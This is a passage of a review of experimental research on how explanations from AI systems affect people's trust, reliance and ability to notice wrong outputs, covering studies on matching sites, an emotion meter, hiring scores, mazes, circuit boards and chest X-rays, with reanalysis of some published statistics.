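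Detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site found either fewer or more matches than promised. When it found exactly the promised five, concise explanations worked better. This suggests that people want reasons when a result surprises them, even if it looks like good news. Extra matches may not have seemed like good news to everyone, though. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, remarked that people who get more matches than expected might think their criteria are too indiscriminate.

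Penn State's press release on the study, *To explain or not?*, differs from the paper's abstract on which explanations raised trust. According to the press release, a simple explanation raised trust when the site found more matches than promised, and people needed a detailed one only when it found fewer. According to the abstract, detailed explanations were the effective kind in both cases. The account above follows the abstract because it is part of the peer-reviewed paper. The press release also reports that people trusted the site without any explanation when it found five matches, while the abstract reports that concise explanations had some benefit in that case.

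Sun and colleagues avoided one weakness of the grading experiment by setting everyone's expectation themselves and assigning the surprise at random. More detail helped their disappointed users, although it had hurt Kizilcec's disappointed learners, but the two studies gave different kinds of detail. An account of how an algorithm matches people gives a possible reason for the surprise, while a list of raw grades leaves the learner to work one out. Experiments that compare "high" and "low" transparency often vary the kind of information along with the amount, so we can't draw a general rule from them about how much to explain.

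The site had no real matching algorithm. Participants saw two picks or ten because the researchers had assigned them to that condition, so no explanation of the matching could have given the true reason for the number. The explanations still raised trust. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can make people more comfortable with a surprise, but the trust they produced can't have been warranted, because no working system was doing the matching.

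### Repairing trust over time

*A Matter of Trust* (de Zoeten, Ernst and Rothlauf, 2023) measured people's trust at several points while they used an AI system, which made it possible to see whether explanations restored trust after an unexpected outcome. Local explanations helped only after an outcome violated people's expectations, and even then they did not fully restore the lost trust. The effects of general explanations of the system depended heavily on how much people trusted it beforehand.

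This would mean that when a loan applicant expected approval but was refused, a letter listing the main reasons might restore some, but not all, of their lost trust in the lender. An applicant who got the expected answer would trust the lender about as much with the letter as without it.

Trust recovered more fully in *When Robots Say No* (2025), an experiment with two groups of 19 people. It fell sharply in both groups when a robot refused to cooperate. By the last measurement, people who had received an explanation were almost back to their earlier level, with an average rating of 7.89, while the others averaged 6.21. Because trust also recovered partly without an explanation, a researcher who measured it only before the refusal and at the end, with no comparison group, would overestimate the explanation's effect.

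A refusal or a low grade may be entirely correct, but a visible error is evidence about the system's quality, so trust should fall by an amount that depends on the system's record. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). If its first output is wrong, the chance that it is good drops from 50% to 14%, because a poor system is six times as likely to make an error. If the same error comes after 20 correct outputs in a row, the chance drops only from 99.8% to 98.7%.

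People seem to react strongly to an algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". *Trust Development and Explainability* followed people's trust in a personalised assistant over time and found that one faulty recommendation significantly lowered trust, even though the system had already proved reliable. The researchers observed a trend in favour of explanations but no clear effect. An explanation could be valuable if it persuaded people not to abandon a reliable system over one mistake.

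An explanation can also persuade people to keep relying on an unreliable aid. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, while an automated aid gave its own answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions. Those who learned why the aid might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

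Dzindolet and colleagues gave the students a general reason for the aid's errors, which made individual mistakes seem less alarming. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes doesn't show how often it makes them, and the students would have needed the error rate to decide whether to keep using it. If the reason also doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong, they will accept more wrong answers along with more right ones, as the hypothetical loan officer did. To test whether a more specific explanation can help decision-makers catch wrong advice, experimenters have to plant known errors.

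## Why does the same explanation reassure some people and unsettle others?

How people react to an explanation depends partly on what they already thought of the output. In Kizilcec's grading experiment, the procedural explanation was associated with higher trust among disappointed learners and lower trust among satisfied ones. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found a similar split among users of a working emotion meter and interviewed some of them to find out why.

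### An emotion meter with and without coloured words

The meter was a web page with a text box and a gauge. Users wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week. As they typed, the gauge filled and turned green for positive writing, or emptied and turned red for negative writing. The model was a linear regression that added up a fixed weight for each word it recognised, regardless of context. Springer and Whittaker trained it on 6,249 short texts whose writers had rated their own moods, and kept the 600 most predictive words. Its predictions were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

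One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each recognised word according to its weight. Because the model only adds up these weights, the colouring shows nearly everything it does. Few explanations are this faithful, so people who disliked the colouring were not reacting to a misleading account of the system.

Twelve students first tried the meter while thinking aloud. Six saw the colours as they wrote, and six saw them only when they clicked a button at the end. One student in the second group called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy before seeing the colours. The colours did not correct the rating, but they helped the student work out that the meter had rated "my best friend getting arrested" too positively because of the words "best friend".

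Another student had assumed that the meter compared the number of positive and negative words. The colours didn't fit this theory, and the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart". The theory was wrong because a single strong word like "angry" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. The explanation lowered this student's confidence in the meter by correcting a mistake.

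### Where the colouring starts to help

Springer and Whittaker then recruited 41 people online and randomly assigned each to one version. Afterwards, participants rated both their own writing and the meter's assessment of it on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The difference between the two ratings was the expectation violation. Participants also rated the meter's accuracy out of 7.

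The correlation between violation and perceived accuracy was −0.898 among the 23 people who saw only the gauge and −0.175 among the 18 who saw coloured words. The second correlation is not significantly different from zero. It is imprecise because the group was so small (its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.3), but it is clearly weaker than the first.

The published regression combines the two groups:

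perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736V − 1.406C + 1.057CV

V is the violation in points, and C is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the rest. Colouring therefore changes perceived accuracy by −1.406 + 1.057V. It lowers perceived accuracy by 1.4 points when the meter agrees with the user, has no effect at a violation of about 1.3 points (1.406 ÷ 1.057), and raises perceived accuracy above that.

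However, the printed p-values don't fit these numbers. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error gives the test statistic that determines its p-value. For violation this is 1.736 ÷ 0.601, or 2.9, which implies a p-value of about 0.006, but the printed value is below 0.0001. For colouring it is 1.406 ÷ 0.198, or 7.1, which implies a p-value far below the printed 0.007. The p-values fit if the violation row's coefficient and standard error were swapped with the colouring row's. The break-even point would then be 1.736 ÷ 1.057, or about 1.6 points.

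So the crossover lies at about 1.3 to 1.6 points, and 1.6 is more likely. The last coefficient, 1.057, is the difference between the two groups' slopes, so it can't be more precise than the slope for one group alone. Its standard error is 0.441, which rules out 0.601 for the violation row. With the two rows exchanged, the regression predicts these ratings:

| Expectation violation | Accuracy rating, gauge only | Accuracy rating, coloured words |
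|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 point | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 points | 2.8 | 4.2 |

People rated in whole points, so the printing error makes little practical difference. On either reading, colouring lowered perceived accuracy when the gap was zero or one point and raised it when the gap was two or more.

The evidence for the harm is firmer than the evidence for the benefit. The median user called the meter "accurate", so probably only a few people saw a large gap between its rating and their own. As in Kizilcec's experiment, surprise was not randomly assigned, and people rated their own writing only after seeing the meter, which may have influenced their ratings. Seventeen of the 41 said they had changed their writing to affect the meter, though this made no significant difference to the result.

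### Was the lost confidence deserved?

In *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter paper on the same 41 people, one user complains, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." Another had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the meter treat "thrilled" as very positive. The gauge alone would have hidden these faults. Yet the second user also thought the meter "did a good job on the whole", so one person could be both unsettled by the details and reassured overall.

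Some complaints were mistaken. Several interviewed students objected that the meter treated the word "I" as slightly negative, when they thought it should be neutral. But psychologists have found that people use "I" more when they are depressed or in a low mood. The explanation accurately showed a real pattern the model had learned, but the students took it for an error.

Whether colouring improved people's judgement depends on what they were judging. If they were rating a single verdict, perceived accuracy should fall as the gap between the meter's verdict and their own grows. Without the colours, it did so almost perfectly, but with them, people who disagreed with the meter by three points still rated its accuracy at about 4 out of 7. If they were rating the meter in general, the lower scores from satisfied users seem more sensible, because the model explained only a quarter of the variation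 in people's moods when tested on new texts, and one good reading did not justify a top score.

A companion experiment supports the idea that some confidence in the plain gauge was unearned. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people used both versions. Beforehand they expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate, but afterwards they split evenly, 37 to 37, over which they would use again. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge, which gave no explanation, said it took the whole of their writing into account, but it ran on the same model as the coloured version and couldn't do this.

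### Surprise and close reading

Dual-process theories distinguish quick, approximate thinking from slow, careful thinking. Springer and Whittaker use one such theory, the elaboration likelihood model, in which people sometimes weigh the content of a message and sometimes rely on cues such as its length or the speaker's attractiveness. On this view, people get by with a rough notion of how an AI system works until it surprises them, and only then examine it closely.

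In *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) tested this with 53 new users. The meter interrupted them three times as they wrote. Each time, they reported how far its rating was from their own and could look at the coloured words for as long as they liked. They looked longer when the gap was larger (p = 0.03), although the effect was small.

Surprise also makes people want an explanation. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described household robots doing unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Thirty-three people gave 120 responses. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, so someone with a 50% chance of wanting one would have a 77% chance if they were one point more surprised.

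*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that surprised users ask why the system did not do what they expected, which calls for a counterfactual explanation. This fits the ratings Wang and colleagues collected. People rated the robot's explanations about 1.5 out of 5 for usefulness when it stated its action or general goal, but 4.4 when it gave the circumstance behind the action, such as being unable to open the dishwasher while holding something.

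Close reading explains why the colours helped people whom the meter had surprised, since they were looking for a reason and the colours gave them one. Without the colours, some people guessed that the meter was responding to their typing speed. But close reading doesn't explain why satisfied users lost confidence, since they should have paid little attention to the colours. Perhaps the colours were hard to ignore because the words changed colour as users typed, whereas Kizilcec's learners could skim a paragraph.

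### Explanations nobody asked for

Springer and Whittaker draw on research on conversation to offer another reason why satisfied users might lose confidence. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people expect speakers to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had experimenters break such conventions, for instance by responding to "How are you?" by asking whether the question was about health, money or schoolwork, and people became exasperated. In ordinary life, we explain ourselves when something has gone wrong, so users may take an explanation they didn't request as a sign of a problem.

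The experiments with the meter don't test this idea directly. The users who lost confidence mostly mentioned particular words that the meter had misread, which is enough to account for the drop. A better test would give satisfied users an unrequested explanation that reveals no errors. If their confidence still fell, the likely cause would be simply being given an explanation.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, come closer to such a test. Their 286 participants looked at 15 tweets that a classifier had labelled offensive or inoffensive. Some saw no explanation, some saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier, and some saw four words highlighted at random. These are the average trust scores for the two better classifiers:

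| Classifier | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% accurate | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

When the classifier was nearly always right, any explanation lowered trust, whether or not it was faithful. We would expect this if unrequested explanations are unsettling in themselves. Papenmeier and colleagues prefer another account, in which people expect human-like reasons and feel let down when they see statistical associations or nonsense. Both accounts fit this result. With the less accurate classifier, which made three or four visible mistakes, faithful highlights neither lowered nor raised trust.

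People's behavior differed from the trust they reported. With the 97% accurate classifier, people who saw faithful highlights changed a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no explanation. These figures are rough because each person had at most about one chance to do this. Still, an explanation that lowers trust on a questionnaire may make people more likely to follow the AI.

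### Experts and laypeople

People know their own feelings fairly well, so the meter's users could compare each coloured word with what they believed. Many people who receive explanations can't make this comparison. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied the difference with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Both groups saw chest X-rays, which only the doctors knew how to read, and pictures of male and female butterflies, which the researchers had taught only the students to tell apart.

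Each image came with an explanation of a hypothetical model's prediction. The explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one, and had a score showing that it was either very faithful or very unfaithful to the model. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2.

Experts trusted a model more when its explanation agreed with what they already knew. Doctors rated models for X-rays 1.8 points higher when a faithful explanation highlighted the right area instead of the wrong one. When the explanation was unfaithful, highlighting the right area still added 1.1 points. Experts gave no statistically significant weight to faithfulness on any task.

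Laypeople seemed to rely on faithfulness, but the evidence is much weaker. Only one of four comparisons, the one with doctors looking at butterflies, was significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Students looking at X-rays showed almost no effect. The laypeople were also given a faithfulness score, which a bank's letter to a loan applicant doesn't include.

Han and colleagues describe the experts' behaviour as a bias, but part of it is reasonable. If a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on the wrong part of the lung, a doctor should reject the model. The mistake is to trust a model because an unfaithful explanation happens to highlight the right place, since the model may have relied on a different area. The doctors had been shown a score that indicated this risk. The loan officer who was already wary of 48-month terms could make the same mistake.

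### Explanations timed to low trust

If explanations help surprised users and harm satisfied ones, a designer might show explanations only to people who need them. Springer and Whittaker suggested that a system should detect when it has violated someone's expectations and explain itself only then. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a related rule based on how much people trusted the system at the time.

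Participants answered 30 questions each. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was a simulation that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

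Trust affected which diagnoses doctors accepted. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When it was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason gave one group no explanations, a second group an explanation with every answer, and a third group an explanation only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower. Each explanation was a short argument for the AI's answer. When people's trust was low, giving explanations only at those times reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%, compared with giving none. Constant explanations helped less, and doctors who received them decided less accurately than doctors who received none. The researchers suspect that people who saw every explanation met many misleading ones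 and stopped believing them.

The timed explanations also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, where under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. In this test, people whose trust was above 8 saw an argument against the model's answer when one was available, and their over-reliance fell from 56% to 42%.

There are two reasons for caution. First, explanations can change later trust, so the low-trust decisions in one group may come from different kinds of people than those in another. Second, the explanation in the main experiments came with a 15-second wait before people could give their final answer, so some of the benefit may have come from having to stop and think. A pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but the researchers didn't test the same pause when trust was low.

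### Correcting trust or protecting it

Low trust can be a mistake or a sensible response to a bad system, and the timing rule treats both the same way. People in the science task got 67% of answers right on their own. The overconfident AI got 64% right, and its errors were random, so it would have been right only about 47% of the time when it disagreed with a person, which gave users good reason to distrust it. The explanations were also designed to persuade, because Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write a "convincing" case for each possible answer, even if it would have judged that answer incorrect.

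With this approach, under-reliance and over-reliance together fell by 9% to 38% in low-trust decisions. Their sum is 1 − (H − F), so the fall means that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just that they kept trusting the system whether or not it deserved it. The largest gains came with the overconfident AI. Arguments for wrong answers are often easier to fault, and people may have been able to check the arguments against their own knowledge of science or medicine, which a loan applicant can't do with a lender's reasons.

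Even an explanation that improves discrimination can do harm if the system is bad enough. Suppose a loan officer with little trust in a system disagrees with it about 100 applications, and that explanations have the following invented effects:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20% | 30% |
| Correct decisions if the system is right in 50 of the 100 cases | 60 | 65 |
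| Correct decisions if the system is right in 20 of the 100 cases | 72 | 68 |

H − F rises from 20 to 30 points, yet the officer makes worse decisions once the system is right in fewer than a third of the disagreements. If a system deteriorates, its users will lose trust in it, and a rule triggered only by low trust will then start sending them arguments for the system's answers.

Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that designers could compare trust with the system's actual trustworthiness instead of using fixed cut-offs. That would require a separate measure of how often the system is right. Trust itself is hard to measure outside an experiment, where few people rate it after every decision. The researchers tried to infer it from people's past interactions, but the results were not accurate enough to identify moments of low trust reliably. Their two simulated systems were also similar in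 quality. To find out whether timed explanations correct trust or only protect it, researchers would need to test a system that is clearly worse than its users and see whether people still learn to ignore it.

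## Do explanations help people notice wrong outputs?

Explanations have rarely helped people notice an AI system's mistakes, and in several experiments people accepted more mistakes when they had explanations. The exceptions are mostly tasks where the explanation makes the answer quick to check.

When an output surprises a recruiter or loan officer who has read the applicant's file, it may be wrong. An explanation could increase their doubt by showing that the system misread the file, or remove it by giving a plausible reason for the output.

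### Six job applicants

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience selecting staff, to assess six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, participants read a CV and saw an algorithm's score, from 0% to 100%, for how well the applicant suited the job. They then gave their own rating on the same scale.

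The researchers set the scores themselves instead of using a working algorithm. Six graduate students in organisational psychology had rated the applications beforehand, and these ratings served as the correct answers. Three applicants got the correct score. The other three got scores 40 percentage points too low, with two getting 20% instead of 60% and one getting 30% instead of 70%. Participants saw the accurate and inaccurate scores as two separate sets, and the order of the sets was random.

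Half the participants also saw a bar chart with each score, showing how much five features had supposedly raised or lowered it: work experience, type of education, final grade, Microsoft Office skills and English. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers shifted the bars down by one or two points on a scale from −2 to +2. One applicant had an above-average grade and spoke fluent English, but the bars for both were negative. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong.

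After rating each applicant, participants reported how unexpected the score was and how much they trusted the algorithm.

| | Accurate scores | Scores 40 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the score (points out of 100) | 14.65 | 26.94 |

People noticed the errors to some extent. The wrong scores surprised them more, and they trusted the algorithm less and gave ratings further from its scores. Statistically, this surprise (expectation violation) accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust and a little under half of its effect on ratings. But participants reported their surprise after giving their own rating. Someone who had just answered a score of 20% with a rating of 60% may have called the score unexpected because it differed from their own, so the analysis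 can't prove that surprise came first.

The corrections were also too small. Assuming participants always moved upwards from the wrong scores, their ratings averaged about 50% for applicants who deserved about 63%. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the scores acted as anchors, with people starting from the number they saw and not adjusting far enough. Participants also moved almost 15 points away from scores that were already right.

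### What the bar charts changed

The researchers had predicted that the charts would make wrong scores more surprising and so reduce trust in them. They found no such effect. People with charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58) but were no more surprised by its mistakes.

Their ratings did change, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. People who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores, but the charts made little difference when the scores were right. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis they ran after their hypothesis had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm it.

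Some of the published statistics are also misprinted. The p-value for the difference between the charts' effects on accurate and wrong scores is given as less than 0.001, but the reported F-value of 7.40 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The table's standard deviations also seem to be shifted by one row. With that corrected, the correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and distance from the wrong scores means that charts drew people about 4.6 points closer to those scores (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 8). The same calculation gives an effect of less than one point for the accurate scores.

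The average rating of an applicant whom the AI scored too low would be about 48% with a chart and 53% without one. This difference is small, but it could keep someone from getting an interview if the employer's cut-off were 50%.

The bars were wrong in the same direction as the scores, so the charts did not hide the mistakes. But each chart also agreed with its score, and a low score looks more reasonable beside a negative bar for English. The experiment didn't measure whether people compared the charts with the CVs, so it can't separate those who never checked from those who checked and still deferred. The errors were also large and came three in a row, and people might miss more of them if they were smaller or scattered among correct scores.

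### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

Early research on explanations looked more promising, because people who had an AI system with explanations often outperformed people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

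Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for reviews or a short argument for logic questions.

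Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, average accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people with explanations tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong (H and F both rose), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

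The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong, most of which people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that because participants learned the correct answer after each review, they may have realised early on that the AI made obvious errors and become more careful.

Researchers also tested explanations that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in these cases. But doubting an answer only helps people who can then work out the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

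### Changing a first answer

The classifiers in that study are now old, but a newer experiment also found that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 283 people who read the records of 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Participants answered first, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was correct about 73% of the time.

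When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but in these disagreements they still gave up about a third of their correct answers and kept about half of their wrong ones.

Most participants saw an explanation in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. All three conveyed the importance of each feature. Text was especially persuasive for people who had no previous experience with AI:

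| Explanation and participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 77% | 73% |
| Text, AI experience | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53% | 59% |

People without AI experience followed the text almost as readily when it defended a wrong answer as when it defended a right one. Those with experience were more selective with text, but with bar charts they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. These comparisons are exploratory, and the researchers did not test the differences between the subgroups. They also ran the text and bar chart versions in a second round with a different AI model, so any difference from people who had no explanation could also be due to the change of round or model.

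Many participants barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. In one explanation, the researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Whenever they missed it, the AI had agreed with their first answer.

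*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to compare people who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction with people who saw it immediately. Explanations had no significant effect on how often either group accepted wrong predictions. Having to answer first made people accept wrong predictions more often, although earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues found that it made people more careful. Two of the four groups appear to be the same as groups in the 2025 analysis, so this is not an independent replication.

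Explanations raised average reported trust when people answered before seeing the prediction (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.20 without explanations) and lowered it when people saw the prediction immediately (3.09, compared with 3.25). A result from an experiment in which people answer first may therefore not hold for software that shows its prediction immediately.

### Placebo explanations

If people hardly read explanations, they may be responding only to the fact that one was given. The idea comes from a psychology experiment at a library photocopier, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of someone in the queue to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% of people agreed, and when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, 94% did. When the researcher gave a reason that applied to everyone in the queue, "because I have to make copies", 93% still agreed.

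Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations. Another ten got real ones, which cited calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. The other ten got placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

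| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo produced nearly as much trust as the real explanation, but with such small groups, the difference between none and four people choosing the salad could be due to chance (p is about 0.09). The placebo text also included a promise that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and all four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the empty reason attached to it. The salad was also not a wrong output, since it suited the mother's diet, though not her taste. The experiment therefore suggests that such texts can persuade people, but it doesn't show that they hide errors.

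A later experiment with made-up reasons had a more mixed result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also read plausible reasons that ChatGPT wrote around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI's suggestions, and they were more critical of its performance. Yet they reported trusting it more, though only 31 of the 80 participants answered the trust questions. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any predictions (70% right, compared with 63%), so they may have had more reason to keep their own answers.

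The content of an explanation clearly makes some difference. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. But this tests whether a reason sounds human, and a wrong output can come with a sensible-sounding reason. The placebo experiment still shows why researchers need to compare real explanations with empty ones, because otherwise they can't tell whether people responded to the information.

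### Explanations that make checking cheap

People may have good reasons for not studying every explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it. A simplified version of this reasoning is that checking is worthwhile if

p × b > c

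where p is the chance that the output is wrong, b is the benefit of catching an error and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a recruiter thinks one score in ten is wrong and would give 20 minutes' work to catch a wrong one. Checking a score is then worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes. If a surprising score makes the recruiter think that the chance of an error is one in two, it is worth spending up to ten minutes.

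An explanation can affect both sides of this comparison. It lowers c if it shows the recruiter where to look. It can also lower the recruiter's estimate of p by making the score seem well founded, whether or not it is. A placebo explanation can only lower the estimate of p, so it discourages checking. A good explanation has to reduce the work of checking more than it reduces the recruiter's suspicion.

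Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people had a simulated AI to help them find the exits of mazes. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without. In hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right, so their reliance on the AI wasn't simply an unavoidable bias.

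This may explain some of the disappointing results elsewhere. In one earlier experiment, people estimated a meal's nutritional content from a photo, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate. The bar charts in the hiring experiment had a similar problem, because checking the five bars meant reading the CV and deciding what each item was worth.

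However, mazes are unusually easy to check, because a person can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A loan officer can compare an explanation with the application and find that the income is wrong, but that comparison won't show whether the applicant would repay.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence from real work comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI system's score, and some also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the image that influenced the score.

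Senoner and colleagues report how often people followed right outputs and overruled wrong ones, which is enough to work out H and F:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: right outputs accepted (H) | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong outputs accepted (F) | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Factory workers: H − F | 79.9 points | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists: right outputs accepted (H) | 72.4% | 82.1% |
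| Radiologists: wrong outputs accepted (F) | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Radiologists: H − F | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones than workers who didn't, without taking longer. A heatmap makes a circuit board easy to check, because a worker can look at the marked spot and see a missing component or a speck of dust. But the evidence on errors is fairly limited. The AI's published accuracy implies that only five of its 200 outputs were wrong, so the workers with heatmaps missed about 4 of 130 chances to catch an error, and the others missed about 15 of 110.

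The radiologists' overall performance also improved, with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without lesions, rising from 79.1% to 83.8%. They improved by accepting more of the AI's correct outputs, but they overruled fewer of its wrong ones. That drop may be due to chance, since each radiologist again saw only about five wrong outputs. A heatmap may also be less helpful here because a faint shadow on a lung is hard to interpret even when the doctor knows where to look.

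### The defence of explanations in medicine

Critics say post-hoc explanations in medicine provide illusory understanding, and worry that they make doctors defer to the AI too much. Hatherley and colleagues reply that the explanations can still improve decisions, and cite the radiologists' improvement as support.

The radiology figures support this. With heatmaps, the radiologists would have read about four more of the 50 X-rays correctly, and they found the same share of lesions as before (90.4%). If H and F stayed the same, heatmaps would increase the number of correct readings whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time. A hospital with a good system could reasonably accept that trade.

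Hatherley and colleagues claim that heatmaps helped because experts became "more likely to overrule [the AI's predictions] when they were wrong". They take this sentence from Senoner and colleagues' general discussion, which covers both experiments, and apply it to clinicians. The figures show this effect only for the factory workers. In the radiology experiment, the benefit came from doctors trusting a fairly good system more, and there is no sign that they got better at catching its errors.

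Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human explanations can be biased and persuade people too easily, as the photocopier experiment showed, and that doctors rely on them anyway. This is a fair argument against banning post-hoc explanations for being persuasive, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which of today's outputs is wrong. As a safeguard, they suggest making doctors wait before they see the AI's recommendation or give their own judgement first. Giving a judgement first had the opposite of the intended effect in the student-prediction experiment, so hospitals would need to test it with their own staff.

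Finally, they argue that an explanation can help doctors justify a decision, especially alongside information about how the developers built the system and how reliable it is. Critics such as Marzyeh Ghassemi object that knowing how a system reached an output doesn't show that the output is true. The hiring experiment supports the objection, since its charts gave participants reasons for scores that were 40 points too low. The information about reliability would do more to justify a decision, and a hospital could provide it without explaining individual outputs.

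*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, also found both good and bad effects of explanations and of telling doctors how uncertain the system is. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper also co-authored by Ghassemi, calls for experts to test AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. A CT scan can provide such a test for a suspicious chest X-ray, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the radiologist found the heatmap.

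## What do the written explanations of language models do to trust?

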